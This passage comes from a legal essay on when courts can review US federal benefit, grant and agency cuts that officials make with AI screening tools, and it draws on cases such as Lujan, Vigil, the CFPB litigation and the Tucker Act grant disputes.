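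The advice in *Bennett* had legal force, while the report in *Franklin* did not. An AI-generated list of proposed cuts has no legal force if officials are free to ignore it, but it might have some if a regulation required them to follow it unless they recorded a good reason not to. Officials' habit of following the list is probably not enough to give it legal force. If they accept 99% of the software's suggestions, a challenger has useful evidence that they approved the cuts carelessly, but she must still challenge the approvals rather than the list.

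*Franklin* also held that the President is not an "agency" under the APA. The statute's definition does not mention the President, and the Court required an express statement from Congress before judges could review his decisions for abuse of discretion. If software draws up a list of cuts and the President personally orders them, nobody can bring an APA claim against him, but people can still bring a constitutional claim or sue the officials who carry out the order.

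Whether DOGE is an agency is less clear. The D.C. Circuit, which hears many appeals in cases against federal agencies, treats a White House unit as an agency if it has substantial independent authority, but not if it only advises the President. In a 2025 ruling on access to Labor Department records, Judge John Bates remarked that the government wanted DOGE to be an agency when that status let DOGE lend staff to other agencies, but not when it brought obligations. Another judge found that year that DOGE was probably an agency under the Freedom of Information Act. That act defines "agency" more broadly than the APA, so the finding would not settle DOGE's status under the APA.

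Plaintiffs can avoid the problem by suing DOGE outside the APA. Four nonprofits did this in *State of New Mexico v. Musk*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. They made their APA claim only against sixteen ordinary agencies. Their claims against DOGE were that it had no legal authority to order cuts, and that its head held a powerful office without the Senate confirmation that the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires. In March 2026, Judge Tanya Chutkan allowed both claims against DOGE to continue. She dismissed a separate constitutional claim that DOGE was refusing to spend money Congress had appropriated, because it amounted to a claim that officials had violated statutes.

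The government relied on *Andrade v. Regnery* (1987), in which the D.C. Circuit upheld layoffs that an unappointed staff member had planned and carried out, because a properly appointed official had final authority over them. Chutkan replied that the nonprofits were instead alleging that DOGE gave agency officials orders. She was assuming the allegations were true, so the nonprofits still have to prove them.

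*Andrade* will help agencies whose use of AI is properly authorised. An official with the power to make a cut can adopt a plan produced by software, just as she can adopt one from her staff. A court might find the cut arbitrary because she never examined the plan, but it would not find that she lacked authority.

### Why a challenge must target a specific act

In *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990), an environmental group challenged the Bureau of Land Management's "land withdrawal review program", the group's name for about 1,250 separate decisions about public land and others still to come. The Supreme Court held that the program was not a final agency action, just as the Defense Department's weapons buying as a whole would not be one. The Court required the group to challenge a particular action that harmed it.

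*Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) applied the same rule to an agency's failure to act. Congress had told the Bureau of Land Management to keep certain land suitable for preservation as wilderness, and the plaintiffs said that off-road vehicles were damaging it. The Court held that a judge can order an agency to take an action only if it is discrete and required by law, because enforcing a broad duty would put judges in charge of the agency's daily work.

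These rules make some uses of AI harder to challenge than others. A formula that an agency applies to everyone gives people something specific to challenge. If fifty officials each ask a chatbot their own questions about which cases to cut, there may be no common rule to challenge, although the harm could be just as widespread.

### Following one cut through the agency

Suppose a federal agency buys a model to find people who may no longer qualify for a disability benefit, and adopts a rule that anyone who scores above 0.8 will lose the benefit unless an official objects. Staff run the model, it produces a list, an official approves the list, and the agency writes to each person on it.

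| Step | Can a recipient challenge it directly? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the model | No | The purchase changes nobody's benefits |
| Adopting the screening rule | Often, if staff must follow it | The rule settles how the agency will treat a whole group |
| Running the model | No | This is an intermediate step |
| Producing the list | Rarely | An official still has to decide |
| Approving the cuts | Yes, if no further decision remains | The approval ends the process and stops the payments |
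| Sending the notice | Yes, if it announces a final cut | A notice that only proposes a cut is still tentative |

Internal agency instructions are the most important category, and their reviewability is the least certain. Courts look at whether the agency treats an instruction as binding. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit reviewed an Environmental Protection Agency directive on air permits because enforcement officials relied on it. In *Venetian Casino Resort v. EEOC* (2008), the same court reviewed a policy on disclosing companies' confidential information and held that the final action was adopting the policy, not printing it in a staff manual. By that reasoning, an agency cannot protect a screening rule from review just by leaving it in the software's settings.

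The agency would do better to tell staff that a score above 0.8 is only a reason to look at the file. Courts generally treat such an instruction as a plan, which people cannot challenge until the agency applies it. But courts also consider what happened afterwards, so if staff cut off everyone above 0.8 without opening a file, a challenger could argue that the threshold was binding in practice.

Even if a court will review only the agency's final decision to cut benefits, the recipient can still challenge the model behind that decision. Under Section 704 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a court reviewing a final action can also review the intermediate steps that led to it. The recipient can therefore argue that the agency trained the model on bad data or chose an irrational threshold.

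She loses the chance to stop the rule before it reduces her payments. She also has a harder time getting the rule corrected for everyone, because the agency can end her case by restoring her payments and keep using the rule on people who don't sue. She may also lose access to a district court, which can sometimes hear a challenge to a policy even when claims about individual cuts must start elsewhere. The drawback of early review is that a judge must guess how officials will apply the rule. This objection is weaker for a fixed formula than for a loosely worded policy, because the parties can run the formula and see whose payments it would cut.

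### Foreign students' records

In spring 2025, the government changed the immigration records of thousands of foreign students after a database search. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) keeps the records in a system called SEVIS, which universities use to report whether students are following the terms of their stay. According to an official's testimony in *Patel v. Lyons*, between ten and twenty employees ran the names of about 1.3 million students through the National Crime Information Center, an FBI index of criminal records. They got about 6,400 matches, some of them for minor traffic offences or dropped charges.

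Akshar Patel, the student who brought that case, was on a spreadsheet of 734 names. A Homeland Security official replied to it within 24 hours: "Please terminate all in SEVIS." Judge Ana Reyes thought the speed suggested that nobody had looked at the students individually. The search was therefore an intermediate step, and the email was the human decision.

The government argued that ending a SEVIS record was not a final action with legal consequences, because the record is only a database entry and ending it does not end a student's lawful status. But the government's own guidance for schools said that a student whose record ended this way lost permission to work and that immigration agents could investigate the student. Universities told some students to stop working or attending classes.

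The students had a strong precedent in *Fang v. Director* (2019), a Third Circuit case about hundreds of people who had enrolled at a fake university that the government ran as a sting. ICE ended their student status in bulk. The court held that the terminations were final because the enrollees could not get the agency to review them. They could ask for reinstatement, but that was a separate, discretionary process. They also did not have to wait for deportation proceedings, which might never begin and in which the immigration judge could not review the terminations.

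Several district judges followed *Fang* in 2025. By late April, students had filed more than 100 lawsuits, and judges in at least 23 states had ordered the government to restore records temporarily. ICE then announced that it would restore the records while it wrote a new policy. Within days, an internal memo gave the agency broader grounds for terminating records.

These orders were mostly temporary, so they do not settle the question, but the courts' approach seems right. A status change that stops someone from working has the same effect whether an official entered it or a program applied it to 6,000 people overnight. The lack of individual review also helps to show that the change was final, since no one planned to look at the cases again.

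### Dismantling an agency

The hardest cases involve agencies that appear to be closing. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010 to protect customers of banks and other lenders. In February 2025 its new leaders told staff to stop work, began cancelling contracts, declined further funding and decided to give up the headquarters. They planned to lay off at least 80% of the remaining staff. The National Treasury Employees Union and others sued. After a two-day hearing, Judge Amy Berman Jackson found that the leaders had decided to close the bureau, although no document recorded such a decision, and she blocked the layoffs.

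In *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (2025), a D.C. Circuit panel reversed the district judge by two votes to one. The majority was reluctant to overturn her finding about what the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's leaders had intended, but held that an unexpressed decision is not agency action. The APA defines a rule as an agency "statement", and the plaintiffs had not identified one, written or oral. The only relevant document was an email of 10 February telling staff to get approval before doing any work. The majority did not consider the email final because it let the chief legal officer approve exceptions, which he did.

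The majority also held that the plaintiffs had combined many acts into one, which *Lujan* forbids. They could challenge the acts separately. Dismissed employees could go to a board, contractors could go to the Court of Federal Claims, and consumers could sue in district court once the bureau had denied or unreasonably delayed a legally required service. Judge Cornelia Pillard dissented, arguing that an unrecorded decision to shut down an agency was "the equivalent" of a rule, which the APA also covers.

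The union objected that agencies could now escape review by not issuing a public statement, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). This slightly overstates the ruling, since the majority would have considered an informal or oral statement. But the ruling would still benefit leaders who kept their plans to themselves. It would probably shield fewer automated cuts from review, because a program needs instructions, which are usually written.

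The majority's best evidence came from an earlier attempt at compromise. In April 2025 the panel had let the CFPB dismiss employees if the bureau judged, after a "particularized assessment", that it didn't need them to carry out its legal duties. Days later, the bureau sent layoff notices to more than 80% of its staff and said it had done the assessments. The panel restored the ban on layoffs rather than check the assessments. The majority concluded that judges are not competent to decide how many employees an agency needs. That may be true, but the episode also shows why the plaintiffs wanted to challenge the closure as a whole, since the employees who answer complaints might be gone before a consumer could prove that the bureau had ignored hers.

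Bloomberg Government's *Full DC Circuit Will Review Trump's Bid to Dismantle CFPB* reports that the full D.C. Circuit agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's decision. The court has not decided the main question. In March 2026 the bureau adopted a new plan that would cut about two-thirds of its staff, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). In June the full court refused to let the layoffs start immediately and asked Jackson to consider whether the new plan justified changing her injunction.

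Both sides then asked her to wait for the Senate to act on Brian Johnson, the President's nominee for director, so that he could decide whether he wanted the layoffs. She agreed on 10 July, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB and NTEU Jointly Seek and Obtain Stay of Litigation* (2026). If the Senate has not confirmed a director by 3 January 2027, the parties must report back the next day. The injunction stays in force during the pause, and the bureau says it can now afford its current staff indefinitely. So far, the plaintiffs have prevented the mass layoffs without a final ruling that the decision to close the bureau was reviewable.

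The Voice of America litigation, *Widakuswara v. Lake*, began with a written order of 14 March 2025, in which the President directed the broadcaster's parent, the U.S. Agency for Global Media, to cut its work and staff to the legal minimum. The agency put about 1,000 employees on leave, and broadcasting largely stopped. In April, Judge Royce Lamberth ordered the agency to bring back the staff, restore grants to affiliated broadcasters, and resume enough programming to meet Voice of America's legal duty to be a reliable and authoritative source of news.

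The government appealed the orders on staffing and grants, but not the one on programming. According to *The D.C. Circuit Has Quietly Set the Rules for Dismantling Government* (Anderson, 2025), the appeals court left the staffing order suspended, apparently because employment claims probably belong before a board. But seven judges pointed out that the programming order was still in force, and did not accept that staffing was entirely up to the government. Anderson infers that a district court may still block layoffs that would prevent an agency from doing what Congress requires.

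This is a sensible compromise because it starts from a legal duty and considers staff only as a means of meeting it. It works best when the duty is specific, such as running a telephone line for complaints. A duty to provide "reliable and authoritative" news is much closer to the broad duty in *SUWA*, and a judge cannot tell from it how many hours of programming are enough.

Lamberth has since ruled more broadly. In March 2026 he held in *Widakuswara v. Lake* (2026) that Kari Lake could not lawfully serve as the agency's acting chief executive. Because a ruling of that kind depends on who was in charge, it avoids some of the argument about whether a shutdown is one act or many. On 17 March he found that the downsizing violated the APA and ordered the staff back to work within a week, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Orders Voice of America Employees and Broadcast Restored* (2026).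 Two weeks later an appeals panel suspended the return to work, and AP (2026) reported that more than 1,000 employees would stay on leave during the appeal.

In *State of New Mexico v. Musk*, Chutkan dismissed the nonprofits' APA claim as an attack on a whole program because it covered grant cancellations, firings and closures at all sixteen agencies. She accepted that an order to close one agency, or a directive to freeze funds, could be specific enough to review. By the same reasoning, people challenging a screening tool used by many agencies would need to identify what each agency had adopted and whom it had harmed.

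### When no official has made up their mind

An Australian court faced the reverse of the CFPB problem when a letter announced a decision that no official had made. In 2014 the tax office wrote to Mr Pintarich that he could settle his tax debt by paying about A$839,000, which it said included interest. He borrowed money and paid, but the office then told him that he still owed most of the interest. The official who had produced the letter by entering details into a template for bulk letters said he had not decided to waive the interest.

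In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court ruled two to one against the taxpayer. The majority held that a decision normally requires an official to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it by some outward act. The tax office's letter to the taxpayer was an outward act, but nobody had reached the conclusion it expressed.

Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He wrote that the legal concept of a decision could not stay fixed when computers were making decisions with little or no human thought. The letter looked like a decision and came from someone with the power to make one. He thought that letting officials disown such letters by citing their private thoughts would undermine basic principles of administrative law.

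Kerr's approach is better suited to automated benefit cuts. *Pintarich* involved a favourable letter, but the majority's test could also apply when software ends a benefit and no official has considered the case. The recipient might welcome a ruling that the letter ending her benefit had no legal force, but she could lose her rights under Australia's main judicial review statute, which lets people seek review of "decisions" and obtain reasons for them. She would then have to use other routes to court.

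American law is less likely to exclude automated decisions from review, because the APA does not define agency action by anyone's state of mind. Its definition covers orders, sanctions and denials of relief, so a computer-generated letter that stops a payment should qualify if the agency gives it effect. Some Australian statutes address automated decisions directly. Australia's social security law, for example, treats a decision made by an authorised computer program as the responsible official's decision.

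## Decisions the law leaves to an agency's discretion

An agency's final decision can harm someone and still be exempt from review under the APA if Congress left the matter to the agency. Section 701(a)(2) excludes any action "committed to agency discretion by law". Courts apply this exception when a statute is so broad that there is "no law to apply", meaning no legal standard by which a judge could find the decision unlawful. The phrase "no law to apply" comes from *Overton Park* (1971), in which Memphis residents challenged a federally funded highway through a city park. They could sue because Congress had barred funding for such a road if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative, and a judge could check whether there was one.

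When the exception applies, a court does not ask for the agency's reasons at all, whereas a court that defers to an agency still examines the decision and can set it aside if the reasons make no sense. For example, if the exception covered the choice of which program to close, and officials made that choice by asking a chatbot, nobody could use the APA to object that the chatbot's answer made no sense.

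The exception doesn't cover most cuts to individual benefits. Congress has defined disability for Social Security purposes, for instance, so a judge can check an automated refusal against that definition. Cuts are harder to challenge in court when they affect a program that an agency chose to set up and pays for out of its general budget.

### When an agency declines to act

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs the agency had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a refusal to enforce the law. An agency has to decide which violations deserve its limited staff and where it is likely to succeed. When it does nothing, it also usually isn't using its power against anyone.

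Congress can override the presumption by telling an agency when it must act. The Court also left open the possibility of review if an agency's policy is so extreme that the agency abandons its legal duties. Suppose a safety agency uses software to score complaints about dangerous workplaces, and its staff never open the low-scoring ones. A worker with a low-scoring complaint would normally have no APA claim, however poor the software. She would have a claim if a statute required the agency to investigate every complaint, and she might have one if the agency ignored nearly all complaints.

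### The health program for Native American children

The Supreme Court extended this reasoning to spending in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). The Indian Health Service, part of HHS, ran a program that provided physical therapy, speech therapy and other services to children with disabilities in Native American communities in Arizona, Colorado and New Mexico. Congress knew about the program but had never funded it by name. The Service paid for it from a lump-sum appropriation, a single amount that Congress provides for an agency's general purposes.

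In 1985 the Service ended the treatment, which 426 children were receiving, so that it could move the staff to a nationwide effort. The children sued and won in the district court in 1990 and on appeal in 1992. A unanimous Supreme Court then reversed those rulings without deciding whether the Service had acted reasonably.

The Court reasoned that dividing a lump sum involves the same kind of judgment as choosing which violations to pursue. An agency must compare needs and predict which programs will work, and Congress provides lump sums so that agencies can adapt. The statutes on Native American health care set only general goals and did not mention the program. If Congress wants an agency to spend money in a particular way, it can require that by statute. The Court added that an agency may face political consequences if it disappoints Congress.

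Matthew Lawrence, in *Second-Class Administrative Law* (2024), argues that courts should abandon this rule. The Supreme Court described such decisions as traditionally left to agencies, but it cited nothing to show that the tradition existed. Lawrence found that the government's lawyer first expressly claimed this tradition in rebuttal at the end of oral argument, and that courts had reviewed spending decisions for arbitrariness many times before 1993. He also finds the rule too vague because the Court never explained what makes an appropriation a "lump sum" or which choices count as allocating it.

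Lawrence's main complaint is about whom the rule harms. Tribes brought 37% of the published cases in which the rule was an obstacle to review, more than companies, advocacy groups, states and local governments combined. Prisoners brought another 15%. He concludes that people who rely on discretionary programs get a second-class version of administrative law.

These percentages support Lawrence's broader point that the rule mainly affects people with few alternatives. They do not show that judges treat tribes worse than other plaintiffs, because tribes depend unusually heavily on federal services and would probably bring many of these cases even if judges applied the rule identically to everyone. Lawrence's historical argument matters less to the outcome in *Vigil*, because the children would have struggled to find a legal standard in those statutes anyway.

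Gillian Metzger, another legal scholar, has tentatively defended the rule because appropriations are short-lived and agencies have to find the best use for limited money. Lawrence once agreed. A judge who restores one program takes money from others, and the people who use those programs are not in court. That is a good reason for judges not to choose between programs, but a weaker one for excusing agencies from explaining their choices. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, an agency could still close a program if it gave a rational explanation.

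Automation further weakens the case for exempting these decisions from review. The Supreme Court left the allocation of lump sums to agencies partly because of their expertise. An official who closes a program because a chatbot ranked it last has not used that expertise, but *Vigil* still appears to protect the decision.

### Constitutional claims

Courts can normally hear a claim that an agency violated the Constitution, even when the law leaves the decision to the agency's discretion. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Central Intelligence Agency had dismissed a technician after he told it that he was gay. A statute let its director dismiss employees when he considered it "necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States". The Supreme Court held that the statute gave courts no standard for reviewing an APA claim, because it depended on the director's own judgment. But the Court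 let the technician's constitutional claims continue because Congress had not clearly barred them. In *Vigil*, it likewise sent the children's due process claim back to the lower courts.

This exception is most useful against automated cuts when the software's instructions reveal an unconstitutional criterion, as they did in the humanities grants case. It helps little when the complaint is that the software was inaccurate.

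### Five legal aid programs and one appropriation

A 2025 dispute over a contract depended largely on a few words in a spending law. The Justice Department agency that runs the immigration courts paid for five programs that helped people in immigration cases, using a contractor that hired nonprofit organisations to do the work. In late March, the department's procurement staff were told, apparently in a call from DOGE, to freeze all contracts that were not "mission essential". The agency ended the contract in April, and twelve nonprofits challenged the decision.

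In *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), Judge Randolph Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered how each program at issue had been funded and what the agency had done with it. Congress had given the agency a lump sum of $844 million and required it to spend at least $28 million of that on the "Legal Orientation Program". A reserved amount like this is called an earmark.

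| Program | Source of money | Agency's decision | Result of the APA claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal orientation for detained immigrants | Earmark | Bring it in-house | Outside the district court's jurisdiction |
| Legal orientation for children's custodians | Earmark | Bring it in-house | Outside the district court's jurisdiction |
| Help desks at immigration courts | Earmark | End it | Unreviewable |
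| Legal orientation for families facing fast-track removal | Lump sum | End it | Unreviewable |
| Free lawyers for children | Lump sum | End it | Unreviewable |

The family and children's programs closely resembled the one in *Vigil*, so Moss dismissed those claims quickly. The help desks raised a harder question, because Congress had earmarked money. An agency has no discretion to withhold earmarked money or spend it on something else, but it can choose how to serve the earmark's purpose. If Congress earmarks money for a type of ship, for example, the Navy can build one expensive ship or two cheaper ones. The appropriation did not mention help desks. A Senate committee report had called for some of the money to go to them, but Moss held that only the statute's text binds an agency.

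The court could review the nonprofits' constitutional claims, but they failed. Moss found no evidence that the agency was favouring some speakers over others, because it had stopped paying private contractors for these programs altogether. In the humanities case, by contrast, officials had sorted individual grants by viewpoint. An agency may therefore be less likely to lose a constitutional challenge if it abolishes a whole program than if it uses software to pick out the grants it dislikes.

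Nothing in the opinion suggests that software chose these programs, but the APA result would presumably have been the same if it had. Moss required the agency to file more documents because he could not tell from the original ones whether it had ended the programs or only the contract. Once he knew what the agency had decided, he did not need to examine its reasons.

Even an earmark may be hard to enforce. The agency's acting director swore that it would spend the full $28 million and run the orientation programs with its own staff. By May 2026, people involved in the program for detained adults said the government had taken no steps to run it, according to Law360's *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights, et al v. DOJ, et al*. Moss had already dismissed the nonprofits' challenge to the adequacy of the in-house programs for lack of standing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's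 *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. United States Department of Justice*. The nonprofits appealed, and the D.C. Circuit heard arguments in October 2025, but the Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in July 2026.

### Grants that no longer serve agency priorities

*Vigil* is less of an obstacle when an agency cancels an individual grant, because regulations often limit the grounds for doing so. In *Policy & Research v. HHS* (2018), the department had ended several grants for preventing teenage pregnancy early. The department argued that courts could not review its decision. Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson disagreed because the department's regulations listed the circumstances in which it could end an award.

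In 2020 OMB added a clause to its government-wide grant rules that threatened to make those limits almost meaningless. It lets an agency end an award, to the extent authorised by law, if the award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". If an agency can change its priorities at any time and then cancel any award that does not fit them, a judge has very little to check. Since January 2025, agencies have used this clause to cancel billions of dollars in grants to states, often giving no reason except that the project no longer matched their priorities.

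Twenty states, three governors and the District of Columbia asked a Massachusetts court to declare what the clause means. On 17 July 2026, Judge Indira Talwani (2026), in *State of New Jersey v. United States Office of Management and Budget*, held that the clause does not allow an agency to end a grant because of goals or priorities the agency identified after making the award.

She thought the wording favoured the states, because a grant can "no longer" serve a priority only if the priority existed before. But she accepted that the government's reading was plausible. The government's best textual argument was that a neighbouring provision refers to "the purposes for which the Federal award was made", while this clause has no such limit.

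The rest of the grant rules persuaded Talwani. Agencies must announce their funding priorities before anyone applies, which would be pointless if they could replace those priorities after making the award. The rules also let an agency end a grant with the recipient's consent, but no agency would need consent if it could declare that the recipient was no longer a priority. When people objected in 2020 that the clause would permit arbitrary terminations, OMB replied that it would not, and gave two examples involving new evidence that a project was ineffective or unfeasible. Talwani added that states must know the conditions attached to federal money when they accept it.

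This is the better reading, mainly because the government's version would make the other grounds for termination almost redundant. This reading also gives judges a standard they can apply. The government had warned that courts would have to work out when each priority came into being, but Talwani answered that they need only read the notice that announced the funding.

The ruling could matter a great deal for automated screening. The HHS tools that look for grants in conflict with the president's executive orders compare them with priorities from 2025. A flag from such a tool would not justify ending a 2023 award under this clause. The agency would need another lawful ground, such as a breach of the grant's terms.

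Talwani's declaration covers only the parties to the case, although other grant holders can cite her reasoning. The declaration does not restore grants that agencies have already cancelled. The states had at least 1,180 active grants, worth more than $5.3 billion, and sued to protect those grants and future ones.

The government is appealing the decision to the First Circuit and asked Talwani to suspend it in the meantime, according to Law360's *Feds Want Grant Ruling Foiling Priorities Stayed For Appeal*. She refused on 3 November 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New Jersey v. U.S. Office of Management and Budget* reports that she saw no irreparable harm to the government, because her ruling did not require it to pay anyone or stop it from ending grants for other lawful reasons. She also criticised the government for deliberately slowing the case, according to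 Law360's *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay Grant Termination Ruling*.

OMB may change the rules before the appeal ends. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* objects that a proposed rewrite would politicise how agencies choose recipients and cancel their grants. Congress has blocked OMB from completing the rewrite through 11 December 2026, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). A new rule that plainly allowed agencies to apply priorities adopted after an award would remove much of the basis for Talwani's reading, at least for awards made under the new rule.

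### Whether an AI policy can limit an agency's discretion

If Congress has set no standard, a challenger might look for one in the agency's own policy on using AI. Courts accept this kind of argument in principle. In *Vitarelli v. Seaton* (1959), the Interior Department could have dismissed an employee without giving any reason. It instead dismissed him as a security risk, and the Supreme Court held that the department had to follow its own procedures for such cases.

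Less formal policies can also supply law to apply, but only if the agency meant to bind itself. The D.C. Circuit took that view in *Padula v. Webster* (1987), where a rejected applicant relied on the FBI's statements about hiring gay people. She lost because the FBI had not given up its discretion. The prisoners in *Heckler* similarly relied on a Food and Drug Administration policy statement on unapproved uses of drugs, but the Supreme Court thought the statement could not override the agency's express claim to discretion.

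Most AI policies that tell staff what they "should" do, or that let officials waive the requirements, will probably fail this test. White House memoranda are a particularly weak basis for a claim because the public cannot enforce them. A regulation that barred officials from canceling a flagged grant without reading the file would be much more useful, because a judge could check whether anyone had read it.

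Such a regulation would still give the grant holder only limited protection, because the official could read the file and cancel the grant again, much as Arkansas readopted its home-care algorithm. The doctrine also gives agencies a reason to keep their AI policies vague, since a firm promise is easier to enforce.

### Claims that an official had no authority

A plaintiff who cannot use the APA may still bring an ultra vires claim, which alleges that an official acted without legal authority. The Supreme Court made clear how rarely such claims succeed in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). Texas and a landowning company argued that the commission had no power to grant a licence to store nuclear waste in the west of the state. They could not use the normal route to court because they had not become parties to the licensing proceeding. The Court rejected their ultra vires claim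 by six votes to three.

When a plaintiff claims that an agency exceeded its powers under a statute, three conditions apply:

1. no statute expressly rules out all judicial review;
2. the plaintiff has no other way to obtain review;
3. the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition in a statute.

*Leedom v. Kyne* (1958) is the model for challenging an agency that has plainly broken the law. Congress had forbidden the National Labor Relations Board to put professional employees in a bargaining unit with other workers unless most of the professionals voted for it. The board did so without a vote. An ordinary mistake of law or fact is not enough for this kind of challenge, and few agencies break the law as plainly as the board did.

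A claim that an official violated the Constitution does not have to meet these conditions. Constitutional and statutory claims can be hard to tell apart, because an official who exceeds a statute has arguably also taken power that the Constitution gives to Congress. Under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a claim is statutory if the official had some power under a statute and exceeded it, but can be constitutional if the official had no statutory power at all.

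The unions in *AFL-CIO v. Department of Labor* lost their ultra vires claim largely because they did not use this distinction. They had standing to challenge DOGE's access to personal records, and argued in part that no statute had created DOGE or authorised its staff to see the records. But the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia treated the claim as statutory because the unions never mentioned the Constitution when arguing it and assumed that the test from the nuclear waste case applied. They failed that test because they could not name a specific prohibition that DOGE had violated.

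The humanities grant holders had a much stronger claim, because DOGE made decisions that Congress had entrusted to the agency's chair and could not point to a statute that gave it that power. The unions would have faced a harder argument even if they had relied on the Constitution. Judge John Bates noted that the president's constitutional duty to see that the laws are carried out might include some power to use data the executive branch already holds.

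An ultra vires claim is therefore most useful when someone without the authority to cut the funding did so, and it will rarely help when an authorized official made the decision badly. The nonprofits' ultra vires claim in *Amica Center* failed along with their other claims. Where Congress has placed few limits on how an agency spends its money, a challenger will struggle to find either a standard to support an APA claim or a prohibition to support an ultra vires claim.

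## Grant and contract cuts sent to the Court of Federal Claims

A grant holder who has lost money, and who has a final decision to challenge and a legal standard to judge it by, can still lose by suing in the wrong court. When an agency cancels a grant or contract, government lawyers usually argue that the case belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but has no general power to make an agency reverse a decision. In 2025 the Supreme Court twice accepted that argument for cancelled grants. Both rulings were emergency orders issued without a full hearing, and appeals courts have since disagreed about how broadly they apply.

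### What the claims court can hear and order

The Tucker Act of 1887 lets people sue the United States over claims based on the Constitution, a federal statute, a regulation or "any express or implied contract". The act only provides the government's consent to be sued and a court to hear the case, so the plaintiff must also identify a law or agreement that entitles her to money. *Court of Federal Claims*, a primer from the Sabin Center, a climate law centre at Columbia University, explains that appropriations laws usually fail this test because they authorise spending without requiring the government to compensate anyone. A contract meets the test because courts assume that a party who breaks one must pay damages.

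Holders of cancelled grants mostly sue in the Court of Federal Claims for breach of contract. The court treats a grant agreement as a contract if it meets the usual conditions, including binding promises on both sides. Some applicants may also be able to sue over grants they never received. In *112 Genesee Street, LLC v. US* (Moore, 2026), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the claims court, let more than 300 restaurants and other businesses pursue claims over unpaid applications to a relief fund.

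The claims court has exclusive jurisdiction over contract claims above $10,000. Smaller claims can go there or to a district court. A successful plaintiff can ask for expectation damages, which put the plaintiff in the position they would have been in if the government had kept its promise, or reliance damages, which cover foreseeable losses from trusting the agreement. Restitution, which undoes the bargain, is rarely useful to someone who wanted the grant. The Sabin Center found too little case law to say whether a grant holder can recover the whole unpaid balance.

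The claims court generally cannot order an agency to carry out a grant agreement (a remedy called specific performance). It also cannot issue an ordinary injunction to stop an agency from using the same software on the next batch of grants.

Companies that sell goods or services to the government work under a more developed system, the Contract Disputes Act. *Contracts, Grants, and the Limits of Executive Discretion* (Woolhandler, 2026) describes how their contracts commonly let the government end the work "for convenience" and pay a settlement, as long as it doesn't act in bad faith. A supplier whose contract was ended after a chatbot flagged it would probably get only the settlement, unless it could prove that the government had been worse than careless.

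### Why the Tucker Act can displace a district court

The APA's consent to be sued covers only "relief other than money damages". It also doesn't apply if another statute that permits suits "expressly or impliedly forbids the relief which is sought". Government lawyers use those words to build an argument in four steps:

1. A grant agreement is a contract.
2. The Tucker Act lets people sue over government contracts, but only for money.
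3. By allowing only money, it impliedly forbids orders that make the government perform a contract.
4. The APA therefore gives no consent to a suit whose real aim is to keep a grant going.

Whether a suit belongs in the Court of Federal Claims depends largely on whether it is really about a contract. Many courts decide this by looking at the source of the right the plaintiff relies on and the type of relief she wants, a test from *Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982). In that case, a company sued to stop the Coast Guard from releasing technical data that the company regarded as its own. The D.C. Circuit let the case stay in district court, although the company had supplied the data under contracts.

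If a charity complains that the agency gave no warning when its grant agreement promised 30 days, the right it asserts comes from the agreement. If the charity instead argues that a statute barred the cancellation, the right comes from the statute, even though there would be no dispute without a grant. A demand for $60,000 is a typical contract remedy, while a request to set aside an unlawful policy is not. Judge Colleen McMahon, who decided the humanities grants case, read the precedents as removing a claim from district court only if both the source of the right and the remedy are contractual. The test gives judges a lot of discretion because a lawyer can describe most grant disputes either way.

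*Bowen v. Massachusetts* (1988) is the main precedent for staying in district court. The federal government had refused to reimburse Massachusetts for some Medicaid spending, and the state asked a district court to overturn the refusal. The Supreme Court held that this was not a claim for "money damages", even though a win would lead to payment. Massachusetts was seeking the money that the Medicaid statute allegedly entitled it to, rather than compensation for a loss.

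The appeals court in *Bowen* had tried to divide the case, letting the district court decide whether the refusal was lawful but requiring the claim for money to go to the claims court. The Supreme Court reversed that part of the ruling. Woolhandler emphasizes this reversal because the Court adopted a similar division 37 years later.

### The Supreme Court's two emergency orders

In early 2025 the Department of Education cancelled dozens of teacher-training grants because they no longer fitted its priorities. A district judge temporarily blocked the cancellations and required the government to keep paying. On 4 April, in *Department of Education v. California*, the Supreme Court suspended that order by five votes to four. It said the government would probably show that the APA does not let a district court enforce "a contractual obligation to pay money". The majority also repeated from *Bowen*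 that a district court may set aside an agency's action even if the government then pays out money as a result.

The Supreme Court's order in *California* was only a few paragraphs long, and lower courts had to work out from it which grant cases they could still hear. Ten days later, according to the First Circuit, a district court lifted an order protecting housing grants because it thought it probably lacked jurisdiction. Justice Elena Kagan had objected in her *California* dissent that the Court was acting with "barebones briefing, no argument, and scarce time for reflection".

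The second order came on 21 August 2025, in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (*APHA*). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, had issued guidance against funding work connected with diversity programs, gender identity or COVID-19. It then cancelled about $800 million in grants. A district judge set aside both the guidance and the cancellations.

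The justices split 4–1–4. Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh thought the whole case belonged in the claims court, while Chief Justice Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson thought it all belonged in district court. Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote. She wrote that the district court could probably review the guidance, but that the challenges to individual cancellations belonged in the claims court.

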